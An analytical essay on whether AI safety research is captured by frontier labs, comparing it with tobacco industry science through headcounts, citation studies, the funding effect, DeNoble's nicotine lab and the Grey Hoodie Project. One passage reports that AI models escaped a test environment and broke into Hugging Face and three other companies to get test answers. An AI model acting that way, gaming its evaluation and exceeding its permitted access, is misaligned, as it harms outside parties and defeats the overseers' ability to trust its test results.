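# Precedents for safety research concentrated in industry and state laboratories: tobacco, fuels, pharmaceuticals, nuclear technology and cryptography

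## How concentrated AI safety research is, and what the comparisons test

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause or could cause harm, and how to prevent it. Researchers train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests (alignment), test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and trace the internal computations behind a model's answers (interpretability). Some people also count work on biased decisions, false statements and harm to users' mental health, and including this work affects any estimate of who does the research.

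Much of the best-known AI safety research comes from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies sell the systems whose dangers their employees study. Tobacco companies, makers of leaded petrol, oil companies, drug manufacturers, nuclear weapons laboratories and the US National Security Agency have also, at some time, employed or paid many of the people who knew most about a danger. Outsiders built up their own expertise in some of these fields, but in others the public waited decades for findings that a company already had.

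Safety research is concentrated in frontier labs partly because the models are there. The people who train a model can inspect its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and can test versions that the public never sees. A customer who sends the model questions over the internet gets only the answers. Many outsiders study models whose developers publish the weights, but the strongest models are closed. The labs also have more money for computing power. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US federal government allocated US$1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. It puts industry's share of notable AI models in 2024 at 90%. The third reason is pay, since safety researchers can usually do other machine-learning work too, and the companies competing for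 them offer far more than a university can.

AI safety research can be concentrated in several ways. A few organizations may employ most of the experts, or they may hold most of the evidence or the access needed to produce it. Their papers may also shape what other researchers read and work on, even if most researchers work elsewhere. The figures for people, evidence and influence are quite different.

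### People

No register of AI safety researchers exists, and the available headcounts are estimates by individuals. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made what she calls a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) and concluded that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives her figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The total includes roughly 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. "Safety job" is undefined, so the total may include policy staff and people who moderate abuse as well as alignment researchers. Still, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives similar proportions for five large companies, from under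 5% of staff at one to under 1% at another.

These are shares of the companies' staff, so they don't show what share of the field the companies employ. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 600 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which together make up one in seven. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any of the companies. The author worked from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, counted only teams that work on technical safety full time, and described the numbers as intuitive guesses. When readers objected that the company figures looked too small, the author agreed that they might be. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years had gone up with each revision and inferred that the current total was 50–100% too low. The author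 attributed the revisions partly to a longer list of organisations and a cruder assumption about how they grow.

The two counts differ more than tenfold on OpenAI alone. Replacing only the three companies' entries with Olson's 373 raises the labs' share of the field from 14% to about 42%. That is surely too high, since it uses a loose definition for the labs and a strict one for everyone else. But a difference this large means the headcounts cannot show whether most of the experts work in the labs.

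Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, assert that most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies, but they give no count. They also say that outside organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, along with security and audit firms, already have much of the expertise needed for independent checks. Both claims can be true if knowledge of how to test a model is fairly widespread but knowledge of the newest models is not.

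Job titles are also becoming a less reliable way to count safety researchers. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president role in July 2026, when its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. A researcher who spends half the week on safety in a merged department could count as one safety researcher, half of one or none.

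### Papers and citations

Publications are easier to track. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used a language model to help classify the papers and counted 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. They credited each paper and its citations to institutions in proportion to their share of its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

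On that basis, the companies produced 1,527 generative AI papers of all kinds and the universities produced 3,578. The company papers drew 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, and the university papers drew 78,858, an average of 22 each. OpenAI's 64 papers averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 62 averaged 131. Among safety papers alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each collected far more citations than any of the six universities. With topic held constant, a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1% and a university paper had at most a 2% chance, so the choice of topic does not explain the gap.

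The data understate OpenAI's lead because they omit some 13,000 citations of its paper on training language models to follow instructions. But citations do not measure originality, and Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that universities often establish ideas that companies then refine. The six universities in the comparison are also a small part of academia.

A July 2026 count covers the 55,794 papers, by authors anywhere in the world, that the main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model read every title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers as AI safety, using a definition that excludes fairness and ordinary factual errors. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Among the safety organisations that the compilers tracked, the frontier labs rank highest if a paper counts for every organisation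 with at least one author on it. By that measure, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. If only the organisation that led the work gets credit, MATS, a training fellowship, has 48 papers, the Montreal institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. The order of those three means little, because the compilers credited fellowships and institutes more generously than companies.

The trend in the conference papers matters more than the ranking. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had links to a tracked safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the compilers could retrieve had such links. Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible connection to the established safety organisations, which include companies.

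The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses the broadest definition. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that ETO's classifier found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. Even with this definition, safety made up only about 2% of AI research. In the data for 2019 to 2024, ETO credits Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles, Tsinghua University with 588 and Google with 363. The ten most prolific companies include the engineering firm Robert Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's articles average about 200 citations, more than twice Carnegie Mellon's figure. Google ranked first among producers of highly cited work in ETO's 2024 analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, but Carnegie Mellon led the next edition and Tsinghua leads the latest.

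| Count | What it covers | Share of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 safety papers from 11 institutions | 33% (five companies) |
| Conference count, July 2026 | 2,328 safety papers, authors from anywhere | at most 10% (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| ETO | roughly 56,000 articles, broad definition | 0.6% (Google) |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | about 600 technical researchers | 14% (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic) |

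Most of the disagreement comes from the denominator, since Strauss and colleagues compared eleven important institutions with one another, while ETO compared Google with the world. Different definitions explain some of the remaining disagreement. ETO can count a paper on the robustness of factory vision systems as AI safety, though it would hardly interest a frontier lab. The conference count also misses preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. It includes only nine papers on AI control (keeping a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm) and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it). Strauss and colleagues gathered material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, so they caught more of what those companies publish.

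None of these counts supports the claim that frontier labs write most AI safety papers. The evidence that the labs are influential is much stronger, and it covers AI research generally. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen somewhat since 2020, while other researchers' engagement with them has increased. Industry-funded papers also cite one another more than they cite work with other funding, but only by 2%.

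### Evidence

The companies' control over evidence is much firmer. They have logs of user questions and model answers, safety incident reports, the data used in later stages of training, and internal test results. According to Strauss and colleagues, outsiders have short public summaries, restricted access to the models, and academic partnerships that usually give the company a say over publication. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company, can see non-public systems and records, but only as far as the company agrees.

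In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This slightly overstates the case for OpenAI, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed the intrusion itself. The claim fully holds for Anthropic, because nobody had detected those break-ins when they happened and the evidence was in the company's own records.

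It is harder to show that the companies' control over evidence distorts what they study. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for risks that appear once a product is in use, including misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial use, and factual errors. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of these risks, compared with just 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' low figure largely to commercial incentives. The companies published six papers on persuasion, flattery and addiction and the universities published 16, which is nearly the same proportion of their output. Relative to their output, the universities published about three times as much as the companies on misinformation, and the companies published twice as much as the universities on accuracy. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to study accuracy, so this pattern gives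 the incentive explanation some support. But a lack of data would explain the universities' low figure equally well.

Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general decline in public AI papers between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that the company was holding papers back for competitive reasons, and note that it had changed from a pure research laboratory into the maker of a commercial product, Gemini.

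### Capture, the funding effect and related terms

Four terms describe what can go wrong, or what would put it right.

Capture occurs when a regulator or a research field comes to serve the industry it is meant to examine. Inspectors who come from the companies they inspect, and expect to return to them, can come to share those companies' idea of an acceptable risk even if no one takes a bribe.

The funding effect is the measured tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that reviews by researchers with money from the soft-drinks industry are much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. The effect is a pattern across many studies, so a single sponsored paper may still be sound.

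Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and withholding or recasting the others. A company that tries five fixes for a fault in its product and publishes only the one that worked has reported selectively, even if every sentence in the paper is true.

Independent expertise means people who can judge a safety claim and do not depend on the party making it for their pay, access or right to publish. The NYU Ad Observatory, a university project, came close to meeting this definition when it gathered data about Facebook without the company's authorisation, until Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in 2021. Researchers can easily meet only part of the definition, and those outside the companies have their own funders to consider.

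### How a company can shape research on its own products

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe six ways technology companies influence scientific conclusions about them. Most of their cases concern social media, especially Meta, and they extend the argument to AI. Few of these methods involve fraud, and researchers may take part in them without knowing it.

The simplest tactic is to bury internal research. Companies are often the first to notice that a product does harm, especially technology companies, whose products record how people use them. Non-disclosure agreements and internal approval of papers keep the findings inside the company. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegations that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children in virtual reality and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta replied that any deletions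 would have been to protect minors' privacy.

Besides burying bad results, a company can selectively publish good ones. Facebook employees published a paper on an intervention that was followed by a large drop in hate speech. The company had intervened during a spike in 2020, and hate speech then fell on all platforms, so some decline was likely even without the intervention. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from Facebook on an intervention that failed. They suspect that failures exist, but outsiders cannot check.

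Design bias enters earlier, when researchers choose what to measure and how strictly to judge it. In a Meta study of benefits to well-being, the threshold for accepting a result was p < 0.1, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would produce one at least that large less than one time in ten. A later collaboration between Meta and academics, on possible harms to the 2020 US election, found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with p = 0.015. Correcting for the number of effects tested raised the p-value to 0.076, and the study reported no significant effect. Under the 0.1 threshold, the result would still have counted as significant. The example shows how much discretion researchers have. Because the correction is good practice and the two studies had different teams, it does not show that anyone made these choices to get a particular result.

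Selective funding influences researchers outside the company. In what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial selection, a company changes what a field concludes without corrupting anyone, by funding researchers whose methods already favour it. Those researchers publish more papers, win promotion and eventually edit the journals. Companies also fund sound research into other causes of the same harm. Coca-Cola funded work on sedentary habits and obesity. Technology companies supported studies of how users spread misinformation, which draws attention away from the design of the platform.

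A company can also make independent work difficult. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to track what spread on its platforms. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Even when a company shares data, it can be late and incomplete. Academics in Meta's Social Science One programme waited almost two years for data, and discovered after publishing several papers that it omitted about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings were unclear.

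The last is what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call performative collaboration, in which a company shares data with chosen academics for its own purposes. For the 2020 election study, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed Meta's approval. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they published. The study plan had been publicly registered in advance, a standard safeguard, but this did not alert the reviewers to the measures.

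Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from cases chosen to illustrate a mechanism, and such cases cannot show how common it is. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry that the researchers should have disclosed, through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. Most of these papers did not mention the ties. Undisclosed ties were also common among reviewers and editors. Papers with ties got more attention from policymakers and the press, and tended not to address the effects of platform-wide features. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would researchers with those interests seeking out the companies.

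It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI safety. Strauss and colleagues describe a pattern close to the one with misinformation. They say AI companies' risk disclosures focus almost exclusively on malicious users and omit harms that come from selling the product as intended. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence against "almost exclusively", because OpenAI and Anthropic reported misconduct by their own models with no malicious user involved. Any comparison has to allow for the fact that frontier labs sometimes announce what their products have done, which tobacco companies rarely did.

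### Four questions for every case

To compare industries as unlike as cigarettes and ciphers, it helps to ask the same things of each.

1. Who held the evidence? The date matters here as much as the name. A company that learns of a danger when everyone else does is in a different position from one that knew twenty years earlier.

2. Who paid the experts? This includes university scientists with grants from the industry, and government scientists whose agency had a stake in the answer.

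3. Could outsiders repeat the work cheaply? If they could, concealment only buys time. A mathematician can attack a published cipher with little equipment, while nobody outside a government can test a nuclear warhead. AI falls on both sides. Putting questions to a public model costs very little, repeating the training of a frontier model is beyond any university, and no amount of money will reproduce a company's private logs.

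4. Who could compel disclosure? Courts, regulators and legislatures have all done it at one time or another, and where none of them could, the public has depended on leaks and goodwill. Freedman and Hadfield want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal under which licensed outside organisations would judge whether an AI company's safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

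## Tobacco: industry money used to keep a settled question open

Doctors outside the tobacco industry found the link between cigarettes and lung cancer, and they needed little more than hospital patients and a questionnaire. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the evidence back to 1939, when two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper on smoking and lung cancer. Two larger studies followed in 1950. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported on 684 American patients with the disease. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked 709 lung-cancer patients, and 709 patients of similar age with other illnesses, how much they had smoked. Each group included 649 men, and two of those with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others.

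This kind of comparison leaves some room for doubt, because something else might cause people both to smoke and to fall ill. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to the British manufacturers, argued that genes might do so. But the evidence against smoking grew and reached the public. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how *Reader's Digest*, then the world's largest-circulation magazine, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952. The next year, researchers in New York showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers, and newspapers across the country reported it.

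How to judge the companies' conduct depends partly on when the question was settled. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that scientists had not reached a consensus before the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, but that the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence before then while denying it in public. For the first ten years, then, the companies were exaggerating a doubt that some independent scientists still had, and after 1964 they were manufacturing doubt.

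### The Frank Statement and the Council for Tobacco Research

In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies met and hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Its founder, John Hill, persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than attacking it. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million readers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares the tobacco and technology industries, quotes the companies' promise to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

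The companies also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. In its first year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet in which it stressed the studies that favoured cigarettes and questioned the rest.

Most people knew the council as a source of grants. Distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board, and researchers at universities and medical schools applied for its money. By 1986 the council could claim more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 published papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. A biologist could win a grant to study how cells turn cancerous and produce sound results without asking whether cigarettes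 were the cause. The grants also gave the companies a list of respectable institutions to cite, and a jury in a Mississippi liability case saw such a list in 1990.

Alongside its ordinary grants, the council funded "special projects", which did not go through the scientific board. Industry lawyers chose scientists whose work might help the companies in court or before a legislature, the companies agreed, and the council paid. In its proposed findings before trial, the Department of Justice (2003) went through six cigarette companies one by one to show that each had approved the industry lawyers' recommendations. Kessler's ruling covers the special projects alongside the recruitment of expert witnesses and several other accounts that the lawyers controlled. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the people in charge of the money would not fund proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous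 or nicotine addictive, but they did fund research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer.

The difference between these two kinds of spending matters for AI. The industry used special projects to buy particular arguments, while its ordinary grants mostly bought goodwill. The scientists who received those grants may never have written anything misleading.

### The nicotine laboratory at Philip Morris

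The tobacco companies had no special control over the evidence on lung cancer, but at least one of them was ahead of everyone else in research on nicotine. In his sworn *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, the psychologist Victor DeNoble describes the laboratory he set up for Philip Morris in Richmond, Virginia, in 1980 and ran with his colleague Paul Mele. The company wanted a substitute for nicotine that would keep its rewarding effect on the brain without harming the heart. DeNoble took the job because he thought he would be making cigarettes safer, and his team tested several hundred compounds.

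To compare them with nicotine, DeNoble needed a good test of whether rats would work to get the drug. He put each rat in a chamber with two levers. One did nothing, and the other sent a dose of nicotine into a vein. A drug is called a reinforcer if the rat presses the second lever more often and keeps doing so. At least three earlier studies had tried this with nicotine, but their designs involved food, which made it hard to tell what the animals were working for. DeNoble eliminated the need for food by delivering the dose in three or four seconds instead of more than ten. He then gave some rats a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and they did not work for nicotine. Rats given a drug that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body kept pressing, which showed that the reward came from nicotine's effects in the brain.

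Some of the results favoured the company. Nicotine was a weak reinforcer, and rats worked less hard for it than for cocaine. When the researchers took nicotine away from rats that had been getting it regularly, the animals' behaviour did not change, which counted at the time as evidence against physical dependence. DeNoble's manager wrote in a 1983 memo that this finding mattered most to the company and the industry. DeNoble says the withdrawal study was the only one his managers encouraged him to publish.

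In late 1982 DeNoble presented the laboratory's work at Philip Morris headquarters in New York, where an executive asked him, "Why should I risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever?" The company nevertheless approved the paper on the lever-pressing study in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it. In July, managers told DeNoble to withdraw it. They never let him submit another finding, that nicotine and acetaldehyde, a second chemical in smoke, were more rewarding together than their separate effects would predict. The company used a code name for acetaldehyde internally.

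On 5 April 1984 a manager praised DeNoble's work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. He was told that the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. His confidentiality agreement had no end date. When he and Mele presented some of the work at a conference in 1986, a company lawyer wrote to say they had broken it.

This is one man's testimony, given two decades later for the government, though the memo and the lawyer's letter support parts of it. DeNoble also cautions that lever-pressing alone does not prove a drug addictive. An outside laboratory could have done the same experiment, since the US National Institute on Drug Abuse used the same basic procedure to test drugs for abuse potential. But few people were trying, and by his account nobody was close to repeating the work even in 1986. Philip Morris could withhold the finding for years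 because outsiders did not know there was anything to look for.

### Barnes and Bero's 106 reviews

By the 1980s the industry was also disputing the health effects of passive smoking, and research on this dispute produced an unusually clear measurement of a funding effect. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium papers and found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. They recorded each review's conclusion, quality, topic and year, whether it was peer reviewed, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

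| Authors | Passive smoking not harmful | Any other conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With industry ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without industry ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |

Of the reviews by authors with industry ties, 94% found no harm, compared with 13% of the others. When Barnes and Bero controlled for all the other factors together, only the authors' industry ties predicted a review's conclusion. After accounting for those ties, higher-quality reviews were no more likely than lower-quality ones to find harm, and peer-reviewed ones were no more likely than those without peer review.

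The study's headline figure is an odds ratio of 88. Reviews by authors with industry ties found no harm about seven times as often as other reviews (94% versus 13%). BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news report on the study, misread the odds ratio and said they were 88 times more likely to do so. Odds compare the number of reviews that found no harm with the number that did not. They were 29 to 2 in the industry group and 10 to 65 in the other, a ratio of about 94, which falls to 88 after adjusting for quality and other factors. The estimate is very imprecise because only two reviews in the industry group dissented. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, though even 16 would be a very large effect.

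The study can't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. The companies looked for scientists who already agreed with them, which would be industrial selection. Abdalla and Abdalla describe an effort by Philip Morris to find European researchers with no previous tobacco connections who might testify against limits on smoking in public. Either way, the result was the same for someone trying to learn about passive smoking from the published reviews. Readers often could not take the funding into account, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose it.

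### Misleading people with true studies

Weatherall and colleagues built a simulation to test how far a company could influence policymakers using only honest research. In it, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A is known to work half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse. Those who think B is better try it a fixed number of times in each round, share the results with their colleagues, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Policymakers, who run no experiments, start out sceptical of B and hear from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who can see every result and passes on only those in which B did badly, without funding or falsifying any research. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing.

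Suppose B works 60% of the time. By chance, about 17% of ten-trial studies will show B succeeding in fewer than half the trials, compared with about 6% of 50-trial studies. If a hundred teams each run a ten-trial study, the propagandist can expect about 17 that make B look worse than A. Pooled, those 17 contain roughly 61 successes in 170 trials, or 36%. If the field instead ran the same thousand trials as 20 studies of 50, the propagandist could expect about one such study.

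Suppose an official thinks that B works either 60% or 40% of the time, and gives the higher figure a 25% chance. A study with four successes in ten is 2.25 times as likely if the true rate is 40% as it is if the rate is 60%, so three such studies lower the official's 25% to about 3%. Each study is genuine and the arithmetic is correct, but the official reaches the wrong conclusion because they have not seen the other 97 studies.

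In the simulation the policymakers also hear from scientists directly, so the outcome is a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's belief in B after each round is

*new belief = old belief × S × P*

where S is the effect of the scientists, always above 1, and P the effect of the propagandist, always below 1. If S × P is below 1, every further round of debate takes policymakers further from the truth, even as the scientists themselves converge on it. A long scientific argument is then exactly what the propagandist wants. Policymakers do better when they consult more scientists, when the real difference between the treatments is large, and when the studies are large. Adding more scientists to the field does not necessarily help. If each policymaker still listens to the same few, the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more stray results to choose from.

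A propagandist who funds experiments does best by making each one as small as possible. With a thousand trials, the propagandist could run a thousand single-trial studies and publish only the failures. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round, much as US broadcasting rules required "balance" on controversial subjects from 1949 to 1987. This slowed the policymakers' acceptance of B even though no one intended to mislead them.

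The model assumes, in the propagandist's favor, that policymakers treat the selected results as an ordinary sample. An official who knew how the propagandist had chosen them would give them little weight, which is a good reason to insist on disclosure of funding. Weatherall and colleagues also do not claim to have shown what happened historically. Regulation might have come slowly anyway, because smoking was part of ordinary life, including for doctors and legislators, and the industry made large political donations.

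The model also fits the dispute over passive smoking better than the dispute over smoking itself. Passive smoking raises the risk of lung cancer by perhaps 20–30%, an effect small enough for many honest studies to miss. Smoking multiplies the risk many times, and few studies of any size would have missed that by chance. To keep the link between smoking and lung cancer in question, the companies had to rely on other methods, such as funding research on other causes and demanding a standard of proof that no study of people could meet.

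### How the files came out

Congress, leaks and lawsuits brought the companies' internal research into public view. At the end of March 1994, Representative Henry Waxman released DeNoble's withdrawn paper. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results. According to Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*, the company pointed out that some of DeNoble's studies had been published, and Waxman himself said the law probably did not require it to publish this one.

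Two weeks later the heads of the major companies told Waxman's subcommittee that smokers were not addicts. The Los Angeles Times reported that they agreed under pressure to hand over their animal research, and that one of them was threatened with a subpoena when he tried to withhold trade secrets. That same year a former paralegal, Merrell Williams, leaked thousands of pages from the files of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson.

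The documents did not always show that the companies privately believed the opposite of what they said. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, Philip Morris told a government advisory committee in 1994 that addictiveness was largely a matter of opinion. In internal slides from 1995, its scientists doubted that nicotine alone explained why people smoke, and also listed biological, psychological and social causes. This view was far from the public position, but an independent scientist could have held it.

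In 1998 the companies settled with most American states. The settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two related bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. The federal government still pursued a racketeering case. After hearing 84 witnesses, Judge Kessler found in 2006 that the companies had committed fraud in most of the areas the government alleged. SEATCA's *Contesting the science of smoking* (2016) quotes her conclusion that they had sold a lethal product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success".

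Her remedies, ordered 42 years after the Surgeon General's report, were mild by comparison. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she imposed only minor sanctions and blamed an appeals court ruling for limiting what she could order. In its appeal, the Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America* argued that she could have ordered the companies to pay for public education and help for smokers who wanted to quit. She did forbid them to re-create the research bodies. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006) records that she also made them keep publishing the internal documents from their American health lawsuits for another 15 years.

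### The Grey Hoodie Project

Most of what is known about the tobacco companies' motives comes from those documents. Nothing comparable exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla compared the two industries' publicly visible conduct. They started with four aims that historians attribute to the tobacco industry's university funding: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions and events, to steer researchers' questions, and to find sympathetic academics. They then looked for similar conduct by technology companies. Their title plays on Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's effort to recruit scientists.

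For the paper, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some time received a grant or award from one of the companies. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received one. When the researchers also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 had ties to the companies.

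The 97% figure leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose ties Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine. Across all 49, the share with known ties is 65%. An internship years ago counts the same as a large current grant. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an essay on the use of weak evidence to resist AI regulation, repeats the 97% as though it covered all the ethics faculty. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, which would make him an affiliated researcher under his own definition.

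A more serious gap is that the study measures researchers' ties to companies but not their conclusions. Barnes and Bero could show a funding effect because they had 31 reviews from one group and 75 from the other, and knew what each had concluded. Nobody could make that comparison with 32 affiliated ethics researchers and one unaffiliated, even after reading all their work. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that people who depend on a funder tend to absorb its view of which problems matter. They do not claim that the companies meant to distort research, and say they cannot prove it. They offer some evidence of pressure on the companies' own researchers, including leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

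Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that some researchers welcomed the paper's comparison with tobacco, while others at a conference called it "conspiratorial". Early readers had told the Abdallas that peer review would catch any bias. The Abdallas replied that medicine had peer review too, and the 106 reviews of passive smoking support their reply. They concede that four elite universities do not represent the whole field, that technology has done far more good than cigarettes, and that researchers often need a company's cooperation to study its systems. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly because readers already dislike it. Mohamed Abdalla suggested to Williams that a central body should manage industry money for elite universities, but he did not expect this to happen.

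### Whether AI companies' warnings serve their interests

The tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, whereas many leaders of AI companies say that theirs could be catastrophic. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay in September, and in November he proposed a law that would require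 risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training.

The tobacco companies also professed concern for the public in the Frank Statement, but they told the public there was no proof of harm. These signatories say that the danger is real and ask the government to act on it.

Critics doubt that the warnings are as selfless as they look. Hiscott mentions one cynical interpretation, that company leaders stress the danger to present themselves as the only people able to handle it, so that regulators turn to them for guidance. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that a large company can afford to comply with rules that would put a small competitor out of business. Other critics think that talk of superhuman AI is advertising, or that it distracts from present harms such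 as plagiarism.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that all of these explanations are plainly false, and that the plots they describe would be very stupid ones. He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both became campaigners in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Second, Alexander argues that the companies' leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence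 with other worried people in October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

The history is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says, and evidence against the idea that companies invented the risk as advertising. The survey also supports Alexander, but he gives no matching figure for company staff, so it doesn't show that they and outsiders are equally worried. The outsiders aren't entirely separate from the industry either. If the Grey Hoodie figures are any guide, many of the academics in such a survey will have taken money from technology companies at some point.

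The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss because it does not require anyone to be lying. Amodei could sincerely want a law for the sake of safety, and the law could still favour Anthropic over smaller companies. Showing that he has believed in the danger since 2013 therefore does not answer Sacks. Answering him would require examining the proposed rules and working out who would bear the costs.

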